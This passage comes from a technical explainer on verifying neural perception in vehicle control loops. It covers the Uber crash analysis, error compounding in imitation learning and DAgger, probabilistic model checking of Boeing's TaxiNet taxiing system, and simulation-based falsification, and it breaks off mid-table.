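Uber had also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Because Uber worried about false alarms, its software waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, to check the hazard or let the human operator take over. The car covered most of the remaining distance in that second. By then it could not avoid a crash within the braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, as designed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

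The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators, and it listed the pedestrian's impairment and weak state oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The unstable labels were therefore one of several factors, and other safeguards could have prevented the crash despite them.

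After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran a September 2018 version on the recorded sensor data and said it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber was evaluating its own fix, and the new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping past positions helped on its own.

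### How fast can errors compound?

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert's actions, such as a human driver's steering. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much worse than the expert such a network can do. Let a run last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1 (say, 1 if the car is outside its lane). Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the expert's expected total cost and $J(\pi)$ the learner's. If the learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, then

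$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof splits the run at the learner's first mistake. Until then, the learner's run is the same as the expert's, so the open-loop error rate $\epsilon$ applies, and the chance of making any mistake over the whole run is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no expert run contains, where $\epsilon$ doesn't bound its error rate. In the worst case, its cost is 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by this total gives $T^2\epsilon$.

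For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be $T\epsilon = 0.1$. If mistakes are independent and the vehicle never recovers from one, about 90% of runs have no mistakes, and in the rest every step from the first mistake onward is bad. The average over all runs is then 4.9 bad steps, about half the bound and 49 times $T\epsilon$.

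Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do have this quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. They also give a better bound for a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations *it* meets:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

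Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the proof, the learner takes over from the expert one step at a time, and each of the $T$ handovers adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree. $u$ is a small constant if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$.

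The same reasoning applies to a modular system if the "expert" is the controller with perfect perception and a mistake is any step where the network's estimate leads to a different command.

*The bound depends on how the mistakes are spread over runs.* Let $\delta$ be the chance that an expert run contains at least one situation in which a deterministic learner would act differently from the expert. The extra cost is then at most $T\delta$, because every other run is identical to the expert's. If 0.1% of steps are mistakes but they all fall in one run in a thousand, $\delta$ is 0.001 and the bound drops from 10 to 0.1. Clustering made the missed obstacle dangerous, but here it lowers the average cost because fewer runs contain mistakes, although those runs are bad from start to finish.

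The problem is worse when commands are continuous. A network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound exceeds the highest possible cost. If $\epsilon$ is instead the average size of the error, the theorem no longer applies, and errors can grow exponentially. For example, a reversing trailer is unstable without steering, and its offset from the line might grow by 10% per step unless corrected. If the expert keeps the trailer exactly on the line, the right correction is zero throughout the recordings. A network that learns to output zero matches them perfectly, but under its control a disturbance of one millimetre grows to 13.8 m in 100 steps.

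A driving experiment shows errors compounding in practice. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded street scenes as three-dimensional models to render new camera views as the car moved. On the recorded route, the driving networks they tested predicted motion about as well from rendered images as from real ones. When one of them, UniAD, controlled the car, its prediction error grew well beyond its open-loop error as it predicted further ahead. Planning more often didn't necessarily close the gap.

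The match between real and rendered images suggests that poor image quality wasn't the main reason. This evidence is limited, though, because the comparison covers only views from the recorded route, and rendering gets less reliable away from it. Lin and colleagues discarded drives that strayed too far from the recorded route when generating training data, to avoid visual artefacts.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

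More recordings of good driving don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering program to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Adding laps by a human expert didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly identical and hardly ever showed how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the program never learned what to do right next to one.

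Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing situations by letting the learner find them:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner drive, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

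With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each. An earlier method that mixed several learners at random still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In theory, if DAgger runs for enough rounds, at least one of its learners has an extra cost that grows like $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single learner on all the situations collected, so it stays high if no learner of the chosen type can handle them. The proof also assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which deep networks generally don't have.

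Step 2 is difficult in practice because it means letting an unreliable learner drive. This is harmless in a racing game, but for public roads it requires a safety driver or a simulator. Step 3 is also awkward for human experts, who have to choose steering angles for a car that isn't responding to them. This step is much easier for a perception network that estimates position, because precise positioning equipment can measure the true position wherever the vehicle goes.

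Lin and colleagues use a related approach without a human expert. They distort the paths that a trained network proposes, render what the camera would see along them, and score the results with fixed rules about collisions, speed and lane position. They use these simulated drives to train an add-on that corrects the network's plans and a second model that picks the best of several corrections. On 70 scenes drawn from the training data, UniAD completed 39% of the route alone and 94% with the add-ons. A comparison network trained on the same generated data completed 72%, so the extra data probably explains only part of the gain. The same simulator produced the training data and ran the test, which may inflate the scores of all the networks trained on that data.

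### When feedback corrects errors

The loop that lets errors build up can also remove them. Suppose the vehicle is on the line with no drift, and the network makes one error of 5 m but is right from then on. The earlier controller, which corrects 0.2 of the reported offset at each step, first moves the vehicle 1 m off the line. It then removes a fifth of the remaining offset at each step, leaving 0.11 m after ten steps. The offsets add up to at most $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$ times the first one, however long the run. This is the case in which $u$ stays constant and the cost of errors grows only in proportion to $T$.

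Feedback also tolerates persistent errors, as long as the network's output still makes the controller steer in the right direction. Suppose the vehicle starts 4 m from the line and the network reports only half the true offset, so its error on the first image is 2 m. The controller still closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, and after 30 steps the vehicle is 0.17 m from the line. Without drift or noise, the vehicle reaches the line with any network that multiplies the true offset by a fixed number between 0 and 10.

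A network with a poor offline score can therefore still drive well, though this may be rare for networks that output steering angles. Ul Haq and colleagues found no such case in 50 simulated scenarios with either of two networks. Such a case is easy to construct for the drifting vehicle. A network that outputs five times the true offset has a mean error of 0.4 m on the recorded images, four times that of the network that always outputs 0 m. When this network is used for steering, the controller cancels the whole offset at every step, and the vehicle stays 0.02 m from the line, closer than with perfect perception. However, the vehicle steers more sharply and noise is smoothed less.

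## What did analysis of the whole loop reveal about an aircraft taxiing system?

Researchers analysed the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system on its own in 2021 and as part of its control loop in 2023. In the model of the whole loop, the aircraft is about 160 times as likely to leave the taxiway on the right as on the left within its first three steering decisions. A later analysis found that most of the danger comes from dark images. The network's overall accuracy scores don't show either problem.

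### The system and its network

A separate planning layer sets waypoints along the taxiway, and the vision system only steers the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. Centre lines have standard shapes and colours, but skid marks, poor light and bad weather can hide them.

Five of TaxiNet's 24 layers are convolution layers, which detect visual patterns in small patches of the image. Three dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 neurons (simple computing units) then combine the results, and the output layer estimates the cross-track error and heading error. On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied, the network's mean absolute error was 1.185 m for position and 7.86° for heading. Both averages are well below the limits of 8 m and 35°.

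### What analysis of the network alone found

Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Case Study*, looked for conditions inside the network that go with correct and incorrect outputs. They counted a position as correct if it was within 1 m of the true value and a heading if it was within 5°. They ran 13,885 images through the network and recorded which dense-layer neurons were "on" (above zero) and which were "off". A tool called Prophecy then searched these records and found 396 rules for correct outputs and 418 for incorrect ones. One rule, which 1,792 images fitted, is that the position is correct whenever five particular neurons in the first dense layer are off.

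The rules helped explain some of the errors. For images that fitted the five-neuron rule, a method that highlights influential pixels marked the ground between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, which is the area an engineer would want the network to use. For one run of images with wrong position estimates, it marked a blue line elsewhere on the ground, which probably caused the errors. For another run it marked nothing, so the network may not have detected any useful feature.

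Errors also occurred in runs of consecutive images. The most common rule for wrong positions held for up to 34 images in a row, and the most common rule for wrong headings held for up to 65.

Kadron and colleagues couldn't prove any of these rules for Boeing's network, because the solvers of the time couldn't handle its convolutions and its type of neuron. They obtained proofs for TinyNet, a much smaller network that takes an image of 16 by 8 brightness values. For 33 of 111 image sequences, they proved that the reported position stays within 10 m. Each proof covers every input that lies in a box around the sequence and turns the same neurons on and off as the sequence's images do.

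That property concerns only the position the network estimates, so an aircraft can be 15 m from the line while the estimate is 3 m. Boeing's network satisfies the property for any image, because its code keeps the outputs within 10 m and 90°. Kadron and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find realistic closed-loop failures using the network alone.

### Replacing the camera and network with probabilities

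Păsăreanu and colleagues put the controller and the aircraft back into the analysis by taking the images out. Their perception abstraction, a simpler model that stands in for the camera and network together, maps the aircraft's true state directly to possible estimates. They divided position into five bands and heading into three:

| Position band | Cross-track error | Images | Correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
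| Far left | −8 to −4.8 m | 398 | 25% |
| Left | −4.8 to −1.6 m | 2,693 | 37% |
| Centre | −1.6 to 1.6 m | 4,084 | 84% |
| Right | 1.6 to 4.8 m | 3,304 | 66% |
| Far right | 4.8 to 8 m | 629 | 36% |

The heading bands are left (below −11.67°), straight, and right (above 11.66°). The network chose the correct position band for 62% of images and the correct heading band for 70%.

The probabilities are calculated by dividing each row of the two confusion matrices by its total. For example, the network classified 4,748 of the 7,035 straight-heading images as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, so the probabilities are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The model makes a new random draw from these probabilities at every step.

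The controller can tell the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. If the aircraft appears to be centred, the controller turns it to correct any reported heading error. If the aircraft appears to be off to one side, the controller turns it back towards the line, or sends it straight if it already appears to be pointing that way.

The aircraft model is just as simple. An aircraft that turns from a straight heading moves one band sideways and points in the new direction. If it goes straight while pointing to one side, it moves one band that way. Turning back straightens it, and turning further in the direction it already points exceeds the 35° limit.

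Together these parts form a Markov chain with 15 safe states, one for each combination of position and heading. With perfect estimates, the controller brings the aircraft back to the line from all 15, so every failure in the model comes from perception errors. PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure. This calculation took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon setting of $N=30$, because the size of the chain doesn't depend on the size of the network.

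### One path off the taxiway

The fastest way off the taxiway takes three decisions, and the published model is small enough to follow it by hand. The aircraft starts centred and straight. It turns right if the network reports "centre" and "left", or if it reports a position to the left together with a straight or left heading:

$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266$$

In the first case, the controller is correcting a left turn that the aircraft never made. The aircraft is now in the right-hand band and pointing right, and it should turn back. It goes straight instead if the network reports "centre" and "straight", if it reports a position to the right and a heading to the left, or, very rarely, if it reports a position to the left and a heading to the right:

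$$0.339 \times 0.377 + 0.660 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times 0.516 = 0.199$$

That takes it to the far-right band, still pointing right. If it goes straight once more, it leaves the taxiway:

$$0.240 \times 0.377 + 0.760 \times 0.107 = 0.172$$

The same calculation for the left-hand side gives much smaller numbers:

| Decision | Right-hand path | Left-hand path |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away from the line | 26.6% | 12.1% |
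| Go straight instead of turning back | 19.9% | 2.8% |
| Go straight again and leave the taxiway | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| All three | 0.91% | 0.0055% |

No other path leaves the taxiway within three decisions, so the total probability is about 0.91%. The probability of exceeding the heading limit in that time is higher, about 1.7%, and nearly all of it also comes from turning too far right.

The controller and the aircraft model treat left and right alike, so the difference must come from the confusion matrices, and most of it comes from the heading matrix. The network classified 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images as left-pointing, but none of the 2,101 left-pointing images as right-pointing. If it had classified those 211 images correctly, the probability of the right-hand path would be about 0.31%, a third of the original figure but still more than 50 times the probability of the left-hand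 path.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the network's general bias towards "left". It classified 4,360 images as showing a left heading, but only 2,010 of them (46%) did. Its 96% accuracy on left-pointing images is therefore partly due to how often it predicts "left".

Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network does better when the aircraft points left, and suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. They also write that the network makes no "blatant" errors such as confusing left with right. This is nearly true for position, where the network confused left with right in 8 of 11,108 images, but it isn't true for heading.

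### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Rules like those of Kadron and colleagues can also serve as a run-time guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues used Prophecy on a separate set of 5,554 images to find rules associated with position errors above 1 m or heading errors above 5°. One rule combines eight conditions on the values of individual neurons. 755 images met all eight conditions, and all of them had errors of this size. Checking the rules takes little extra time because the network already computes the neuron values.

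In the guarded system, an image that fits any of the selected rules doesn't reach the controller, and the system takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it stops operating and hands over to a fallback such as the pilot.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position band | 62% | 66% |
| Correct heading band | 70% | 76% |
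| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Right-pointing images reported as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Three-decision path off the right-hand side | 0.91% | 0.39% |

Raising accuracy by six percentage points or less more than halves the probability of this path, because the path needs several errors in a row and the guard lowers the error rate at each decision. The guard rejected 135 of the 211 images with reversed headings. But it also rejected 840 images whose heading band was correct, although some of these may still have had errors large enough to count under the rules.

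The benefit depends on the next image being better. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, about 1 in 30 million. The long runs that Kadron and colleagues found make independence hard to believe. If skid marks or low sun trigger a rule in 34 consecutive images, the guarded system stops after ten. Stopping may be safe, but it would happen far more often than the model predicts. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the system takes new images, but a real aircraft would keep rolling.

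### How certain are the probabilities?

All these probabilities are uncertain because they are estimated from finite counts. The far-left row, for instance, is based on 398 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how this uncertainty affects the chance of failure. FACT replaces each estimated probability with an unknown, writes the chance of failure as a formula in these unknowns, and searches for its lowest and highest values over ranges that fit the counts.

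This calculation is much harder than PRISM's. FACT could not get beyond $N=4$ within two hours, which allows only three decisions because the model's step count starts at 1. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the intervals on scales that end at 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for breaking the heading limit. The guarded system has narrower intervals.

To get even that far, they left out every error that never occurred in the data, such as reporting a left heading as right, so FACT treats these errors as impossible. Including these errors for the heading limit at $N=3$ hardly changed the interval but increased the calculation time from 6 seconds to 141.

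The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of images. They don't account for neighbouring frames that resemble each other, or for operating conditions that differ from those in the collection.

### Bright and dark images

Watson and colleagues split Boeing's images by lighting and built a confusion matrix for each group. Heading accuracy was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones. Overall accuracy was 70%, so about 43% of the images must have been bright.

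The matrices also show that the lean to the left comes mainly from images taken in the dark. When the aircraft was centred and straight in bright light, the network got both position and heading right in 964 images and reported "centred, pointing left" in 44. In the dark, it got both right in 499 images and reported "centred, pointing left" in 621. When the aircraft was centred and pointing right, the network reversed the heading and reported "centred, pointing left" once in bright light and 23 times in the dark. Camera position alone can't explain such a large difference, unless its effect depends on the light.

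To calculate what changing light does to the aircraft, Watson and colleagues divided its journey into stretches of 20 steps. For each stretch they calculated a vector $b$, the probability of failure from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, the probability of ending in each safe state. Two stretches in a row then have the failure probabilities

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The first term is the probability that the aircraft fails in the first stretch, and the second is the probability that it survives the first stretch and fails in the second. In an example with two safe states, an aircraft that starts a stretch in state 1 has a 20% chance of failing during it, a 60% chance of ending in state 1 and a 20% chance of ending in state 2. An aircraft that starts in state 2 has a 10% chance of failing. The probability that an aircraft starting in state 1 fails within two stretches is therefore $0.2 + 0.6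 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$.

For TaxiNet, they calculated the highest probability of breaking either the position or the heading limit over two stretches, or 40 steps:

| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the line | Starts far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
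| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

Each starting condition only has to hold with a probability of at least 90%, so the other 10% can go to the worst possible state. This matters most for the 3.0% figure in bright light. Some starting states have a failure probability of at least 21%, so the allowance accounts for at least two of the three percentage points. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight in bright light therefore has a failure probability of about 1% or less. In the dark, the same reasoning gives a failure probability of 50% to 54%.

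The pooled figure of 30.7% assumes that each step is randomly bright or dark, in the same proportions as the images. A fleet that made 43% of its journeys in bright light and the rest in the dark would have a similar average, about 33%. But the pooled figure doesn't describe any actual journey well, and a reader who saw only that figure could miss the simplest remedy, which is to use the system only in good light.

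Watson and colleagues also derived bounds for journeys in which the order of bright and dark stretches is unknown. If each stretch has a failure probability of at most $\epsilon$, and the aircraft always starts the next stretch under conditions where that limit still holds, then the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For bright stretches, they proved this with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, one of their proofs uses $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a bound of 97% over ten stretches, too high to be useful.

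The same method showed that a simulated model race car, which used lidar instead of a camera, was more likely to fail on a track of four left turns than on one of four right turns. When the car started centred and straight, its probability of failure was up to 34% on the left-turn track and 7% on the right-turn track.

### Errors that depend on each other

Păsăreanu and colleagues drew position and heading errors independently to keep their model simple, while Watson and colleagues counted them in pairs. This difference seems to matter a lot. Over 40 decisions from a centred, straight start, the first model gives a failure probability of about 59%, while the pooled version of the second gives at most 29% once the allowance for bad starts is removed.

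One large group of errors may partly explain the gap. In the dark, when the aircraft was left of the line and pointing straight, the network output "centred, pointing left" for 765 images and the correct state for only 125. Both parts of that output are wrong, but the controller still turns right, as it would for the correct state. Drawing position and heading errors independently breaks up such pairs and produces wrong commands that the real network might rarely cause. Other differences between the two models may also contribute.

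Drawing errors independently at each step can have the opposite effect. An aircraft that starts centred and straight has a 25.6% chance of being reported as "centred, pointing left", which makes the controller turn it right. If the next image produces the same report, the controller turns it right again and the aircraft breaks the heading limit. With independent draws, the chance of breaking that limit within two decisions is only 1%. If the false report always lasted for two images, the chance would be about 26%. The runs of errors in the earlier study, which a single confusion matrix does not capture, suggest that the actual chance is between these figures.

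### Conditions that change

The probabilities also assume that images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images. Splitting the images by lighting relaxes this assumption for that condition only. Rain, worn paint or another airport could each need its own matrix, and someone has to anticipate each condition and collect images of it.

Even in constant light, the distribution can change within a band. An aircraft that drifts from the centre into the right-hand band enters at the band's inner edge, 1.6 m from the line, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to make the network output "centre". But the matrix uses the average error rate over the whole band, from 1.6 to 4.8 m. Watson and colleagues note that dividing the state into bands can introduce such inaccuracies, and they assume that the probabilities depend only on the band and the lighting.

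One response is to check the model again before using it somewhere new. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model with ranges of probabilities instead of single values, then uses runs recorded in the new environment to estimate how likely the true values there are to still fall within those ranges. Without this check, the paper's proofs apply only to the original environment.

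### Coarse steps

In the model, a single decision can move the aircraft from one band to the next, a typical distance of 3.2 m. At 5 m/s and a heading of 23°, a real aircraft would need about 1.6 seconds to move that far sideways. A camera taking ten pictures a second would give the network 16 chances to estimate the position correctly in that time. If the network's errors were independent, the controller could correct most of them before the aircraft had gone far. But if an error lasted for all 16 images, the coarse model would be more accurate.

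*SAVER* (2024) uses a finer model, in which a Cessna taxies at 5 m/s and the steering angle varies smoothly with the estimated position and heading:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

Here $p$ is the cross-track position in metres and $\theta$ is the heading in degrees. With correct estimates, an aircraft 5 m to one side of the centre line with a heading of 10° gets a steering angle of −8.1°, far gentler than a jump of a whole band. From that start, with noise added to shrunken camera images, the aircraft had to be within 1 m of the centre line after 100 m. An analysis based on 381 samples found that it couldn't do this with a probability of at least 90%. Missing a one-metre target is much less serious than leaving the taxiway, so this result doesn't confirm the coarse model's failure rates.

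Other researchers have kept the motion continuous and modelled the images too. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* combines nonlinear aircraft motion with a learned image generator. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how researchers searched for failures of Boeing's system and retrained its network.

Watson and colleagues advise taking their high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract. The lean to the left and the poor results in the dark are more reliable, since both appear in the image counts, which don't depend on a model of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers likewise cared more about trends than exact probabilities, and they began retraining the network based on the confusion matrices.

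## How do searches in simulation find failures of the whole loop?

Păsăreanu and colleagues made the taxiing system small enough to analyse by replacing its camera images with error probabilities. Other researchers keep the images and generate them in a simulator, where the real network steers a simulated vehicle. Each run takes seconds or minutes and covers only one starting position in one set of conditions. Because researchers can do so few runs, their choice of runs matters.

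Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the system violates a property. It usually goes like this:

1. Describe the scene with a few numbers, such as the vehicle's starting position, the time of day and the amount of rain.
2. Pick values for these numbers and simulate the whole loop.
3. Score how close the run came to violating the property.
4. Let an optimiser use the scores so far to pick the next scene, and repeat from step 2.

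The search ends when it finds a violation or runs out of time. Describing the scene with a few numbers makes the search much smaller than varying every pixel would. One search of the taxiing system used six numbers. Such descriptions also keep the failures realistic, because they vary conditions an aircraft will meet, such as early morning light.

### Scoring a near miss

If the simulator reported only "pass" or "fail", a thousand passes would give the optimiser no hint where to look next. Falsification tools therefore use a number called robustness. (It has little to do with the local robustness of a network.) A property written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, gets a score $\rho$ that is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. A few rules are enough to compute it:

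- A condition such as "within 1.5 m of the line" scores its margin, $1.5 - |x|$.
- "Not A" scores the negative of A's score.
- "A and B" scores the lower of the two scores.
- "Always A" scores the lowest value that A takes over time.
- "Eventually A" scores the highest.

Boeing's main requirement for its taxiing system was to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. For runs that start further away, a weaker version gives the aircraft ten seconds to get there, after which it has to stay. The rules turn this into

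$$\rho = \max_{0 \le s \le 10}\ \min_{t \ge s}\ (1.5 - |x_t|)$$

Here is an invented run, sampled every five seconds:

| Time | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s | 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line (m) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Margin (m) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Lowest margin from then on (m) | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

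The highest value in the last row within the first ten seconds is 0.3, so the run passes with 0.3 m to spare. If the aircraft had been 1.9 m from the line at 20 seconds, the score would have been −0.4. If one scene scores 0.3 and another scores 1.2, an optimiser will try more scenes like the first, which came closer to failing.

When a score combines margins in different units, their scaling can change which case ranks as worse. For example, the limits might be 8 m and 35°, with the smaller margin as the score. An aircraft 1 m from the line with a heading error of 33° has margins of 7 m and 2°, so it scores 2. An aircraft 7 m from the line and pointing straight scores 1, so it ranks as worse. Dividing each margin by its limit changes the scores to 0.06 and 0.125, which reverses the order. The score guides the search, so the scaling can determine which failures it finds.

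### Images that matter to an emergency brake

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) narrowed the search before looking at any images. Their simulated car brakes automatically for a stationary car ahead. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect the other car. Each run starts with the moving car travelling at 0 to 40 mph, 0 to 60 m from the stationary one, and the car must never hit it.

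They first simulated the system with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. If a starting condition leads to a crash even with the first classifier, better perception won't prevent it. If it is safe even with the second, the network's mistakes there are harmless. The starting conditions that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second form the region of uncertainty, and the search for images that the network misclassifies can concentrate on these. For braking, missing the obstacle in every frame is presumably the worst a classifier can do. A steering controller may react worse to intermittent errors than to constant ones, so this method could wrongly label some of its starting conditions safe.

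To search the images, they put a car into a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 combinations and interpolated between the results. On 300 new scenes, the interpolation disagreed with the real network 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3, which is accurate enough to suggest where to look. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise cars in either lane.

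They then simulated the whole loop with AlexNet and dim pictures. The score is the smallest distance to the obstacle, and it is negative when the simulated car drives on through it:

| Start | Position of the car ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m away | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m away | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m away | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m away | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
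| 31 mph, 56 m away | Left | 12.41 |

Some classifier errors did no harm. When the car started at 25 mph from 45 m away, the classifier made a mistake but the score was 7.67. Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 m ahead, but this made no difference because the system relied on radar at that distance.

In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to spot cows on the road in a driving simulator. It got 95% of its validation images right, or about 190 out of 200. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of scenes that the network got wrong. In most simulations with these images, the car hit the cow.

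An image-level test can expose all these misses, since the search for misclassified images was open-loop. The 95% score is an average, so it didn't show them individually. But an image-level test would have listed the misses at 4.88 m and 40 m together, and only the simulation showed which one leads to a crash.

### Tracing the taxiing system's failures

Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures in Boeing's system with VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses scenes, monitors the property and records the scores. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their Scenic program places the aircraft up to 8 m from the centre line, up to 2,000 m along a runway and up to 30° off course, at a time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two times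 out of three, the program picks no rain and any of six cloud types. Otherwise it picks a rain level from 25% to 100% and clouds that go with rain. Each run lasts 30 seconds.

Finding failures at this stage did not require an optimiser. In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the ten-second requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

Plotting the score against each scene parameter gave the first clues to why the aircraft failed. It did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. It also veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Performance was unexpectedly erratic on clear afternoons, when the picture is bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they repeated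 the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

To find out which component was at fault, they reran the failed simulations with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the controller worked when its inputs were accurate, and the network's errors had caused the failures.

They retrained the network on images from the same Scenic program, keeping the number of images the same:

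| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the runway's start and at the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The evenly spread scenes come from a Halton sequence, which fills gaps more regularly than random numbers do. In one dimension it begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8.

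VerifAI can also locate the problem areas automatically with cross-entropy sampling, which draws a batch of scenes, shifts the probabilities towards scenes with the worst scores, and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the network trained on random scenes, the sampler put about 79% of the probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, around the crossing.

Training on the failures it found was less successful. Fremont and colleagues took the network with the 82% pass rate and trained it further with 20% more images. More random scenes raised the rate to 85%, scenes from the cross-entropy search left it at 82%, and scenes from the crossing lowered it to 73%. The network in the table that was retrained with extra crossing scenes also did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. These comparisons seem to involve only one trained network for each set of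 added images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The test scenes also came from the program that supplied most of the training images, which probably raises the retrained networks' scores. Even so, 14% of the best network's runs failed, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, though this one was only a prototype.

An image test would probably have exposed the problems with early mornings, the shadow and the crossing if someone had collected images of each and sorted the errors by condition. With the simulations, the engineers didn't have to guess those conditions in advance. They could also see the consequence of each one, such as leaving the runway at the crossing, which an error in metres doesn't show.

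### Mapping every start that ends in failure

A search returns individual failures. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead mapped all the starting states from which the taxiing system leaves the runway, which in their simulation means getting 10 m from the centre line. They used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to failure, here 10 m minus the distance from the line. The value of a state is the smallest distance to failure that the aircraft will reach later if the network steers it from there:

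$$V(x,t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

The value is also the robustness score of "always stay on the runway" for that start. If it is zero or negative, the aircraft leaves the runway before time $T$.

The efficient way to compute these values is to work backwards. The future from any state consists of one short step plus the future from wherever that step leads, so the value is the lower of $l(x)$ and the value of the next state. Suppose a runway has edges 3 m from the centre line, and the network mistakes a marking on the right for the centre line:

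| Position | Distance to the edge | Next position | Value, looking one step ahead | Value, looking two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 m | 1 | −1 m | 1 | 1 |
| −1 m | 2 | 0 m | 2 | 2 |
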